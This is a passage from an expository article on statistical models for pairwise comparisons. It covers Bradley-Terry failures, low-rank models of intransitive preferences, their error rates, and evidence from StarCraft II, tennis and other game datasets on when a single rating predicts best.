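The comparisons in each dataset form a path, so Bradley-Terry fits each dataset exactly and puts a above c by 0.41. In the combined data, c beats b and b beats a by very large margins, and the fit puts c above a by 3.90. It then predicts that a beats c 2% of the time, although a won 12 of their 20 comparisons. No Bradley-Terry model comes close to fitting these data, so the reversal is also a sign that the model is wrong. Such failures are less common than majority reversals. For Thurstone with three alternatives, they occurred in about 1.5% of random pairs of datasets.

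### Models without a single scale

When the majorities themselves run in a circle, no ranking can agree with all of them, and a better F does not help. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, keep the logistic function but replace the utility gap with a separate number m_ij for each pair:

P(i beats j) = L(m_ij), with m_ji = −m_ij.

Without further restrictions, a result for one pair would reveal nothing about any other. They therefore assume that the table of all these numbers has approximately low rank, which means that a few patterns explain most of it. In the simplest case, each alternative has two coordinates, x and y, and

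m_ij = x_i·y_j − y_i·x_j.

Suppose each alternative i has two coordinates, x_i and y_i, and the log-odds that i beats j are x_i y_j − x_j y_i. If every y equals 1, the log-odds are the gap x_i − x_j, and the model is Bradley-Terry. If three alternatives lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next 70% of the time, so the majorities form a cycle. The table of log-odds has rank 2 in both cases. Tables of higher rank need more pairs of coordinates, which might represent different skills or strategies.

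Models that allow intransitive preferences usually have likelihoods with several peaks. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, show that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood can produce such preferences. A short argument shows this for models in which each alternative has its own parameters. Let the log-probability that i beats j be a concave function of the parameters of i and j. Then the average of the log-probabilities that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a is at most the log-probability of a win when both competitors have the average parameters of a, b and c. Two identical competitors win equally often, so this bound is log(1/2), and the product of the three probabilities is at most 1/8. A majority cycle is therefore impossible, because all three probabilities would be above 1/2 and their product would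 be above 1/8.

Lee and Chen avoid this problem by estimating the table itself instead of coordinates for each alternative. To keep the rank low, they limit the table's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values, to C·n. The log-likelihood is concave in the entries m_ij and the set of tables within this limit is convex, so every local maximum is also a global maximum. Makhijani and Ugander suggest a different model, which decides each comparison by the majority result of several random utility models. With three such models, it can reproduce any probabilities for three alternatives.

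The extra freedom makes estimation harder. If all pairs meet with similar probability p, of order at least log n/n, the average squared error of Lee and Chen's estimated probabilities is at most a constant times

C/√(np).

It has been proved that no method can improve on this rate in general. When every pair of alternatives is compared, the error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of alternatives, compared with roughly 1/n under strong transitivity. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many alternatives instead of about twice as many.

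Lee and Chen tested the model on two sets of real results. The first came from the video game StarCraft II, with 1,958 players, and only 1.9% of pairs had met. The model correctly predicted 76.6% of held-out games, compared with 71.3% for Bradley-Terry. In men's professional tennis, Bradley-Terry was slightly better, with 65.8% against 65.2%. They suggest that StarCraft players can choose between strategies that beat one another in a cycle, while professional tennis players have few weaknesses that only some opponents can exploit.

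They also report that 70% of the triplets of StarCraft players violate transitivity according to the fitted model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they count any failure of strong transitivity, which need not be a cycle, and a table of independent random probabilities would fail in 75% of triplets. The better predictions are more convincing, but they may have another cause. The researchers split the games at random rather than by date, so a model with a number for each pair could partly capture how strong the two players were around the time they played.

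### Sparse data favour simple models

Tang and colleagues reached a different result for StarCraft II when they predicted each game from earlier games only. They compared three kinds of rating system. The simplest, such as chess's Elo system, gives each player one rating. After each game, Elo raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's in proportion to how unexpected the result was. The second kind, Elo2k, gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles. The third estimates the probability of a win using only the two players' past games against each other, and moves the estimate towards one half when there are few such games.

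The table shows the average prediction loss for four of the eight datasets. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time gives 0.693. The one-rating column shows the best of three systems that use one rating.

| Data | Games per player | One rating | Elo2k | Separate estimate per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 39 | 0.5689 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
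| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone card decks | 4,626 | 0.6893 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

A system with one rating per competitor had the lowest loss in seven of the eight datasets, although the Bradley-Terry model was wrong for all eight. The flexible systems did best only on the Hearthstone data, which has 27 decks and thousands of games for each. In another dataset, Elo2k had no advantage over Elo even with over 23,000 comparisons per competitor, because its best possible fit was hardly better than Elo's.

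Tang and colleagues explain these results by splitting the loss into two parts. The first is the loss of the best fixed ratings chosen with hindsight, which is higher for a simple model if that model is wrong. The second is the extra loss from learning the ratings during play. For Elo with suitable step sizes, this extra loss per game is at most a constant times √(N/T) for N players and T games, even if the model is wrong and players' strengths change. Flexible systems have more numbers to learn. In simulations with 100,000 games, the single rating did well with 1,000 players, but the flexible systems could outperform it with 100 players, who each played ten times as many games.

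Suppose a player's true chance of beating an opponent is 60% and Bradley-Terry estimates it at 65%, a squared error of 0.0025. The player's share of wins in m games against that opponent has a variance of 0.24/m, so on average it is more accurate than the Bradley-Terry estimate only after 96 games. In most of these datasets, few pairs play nearly that many.

This supports using simple models to predict results, but good predictions do not guarantee a correct ranking. In the example with five players, Bradley-Terry gives the exact probability for all four pairs that meet, yet it ranks players 2 and 3 in the wrong order. Testing its predictions on more games from the same schedule would never reveal the error. A few dozen games between players 2 and 3 would, because the model gives player 2 only about a 2% chance of winning each one.
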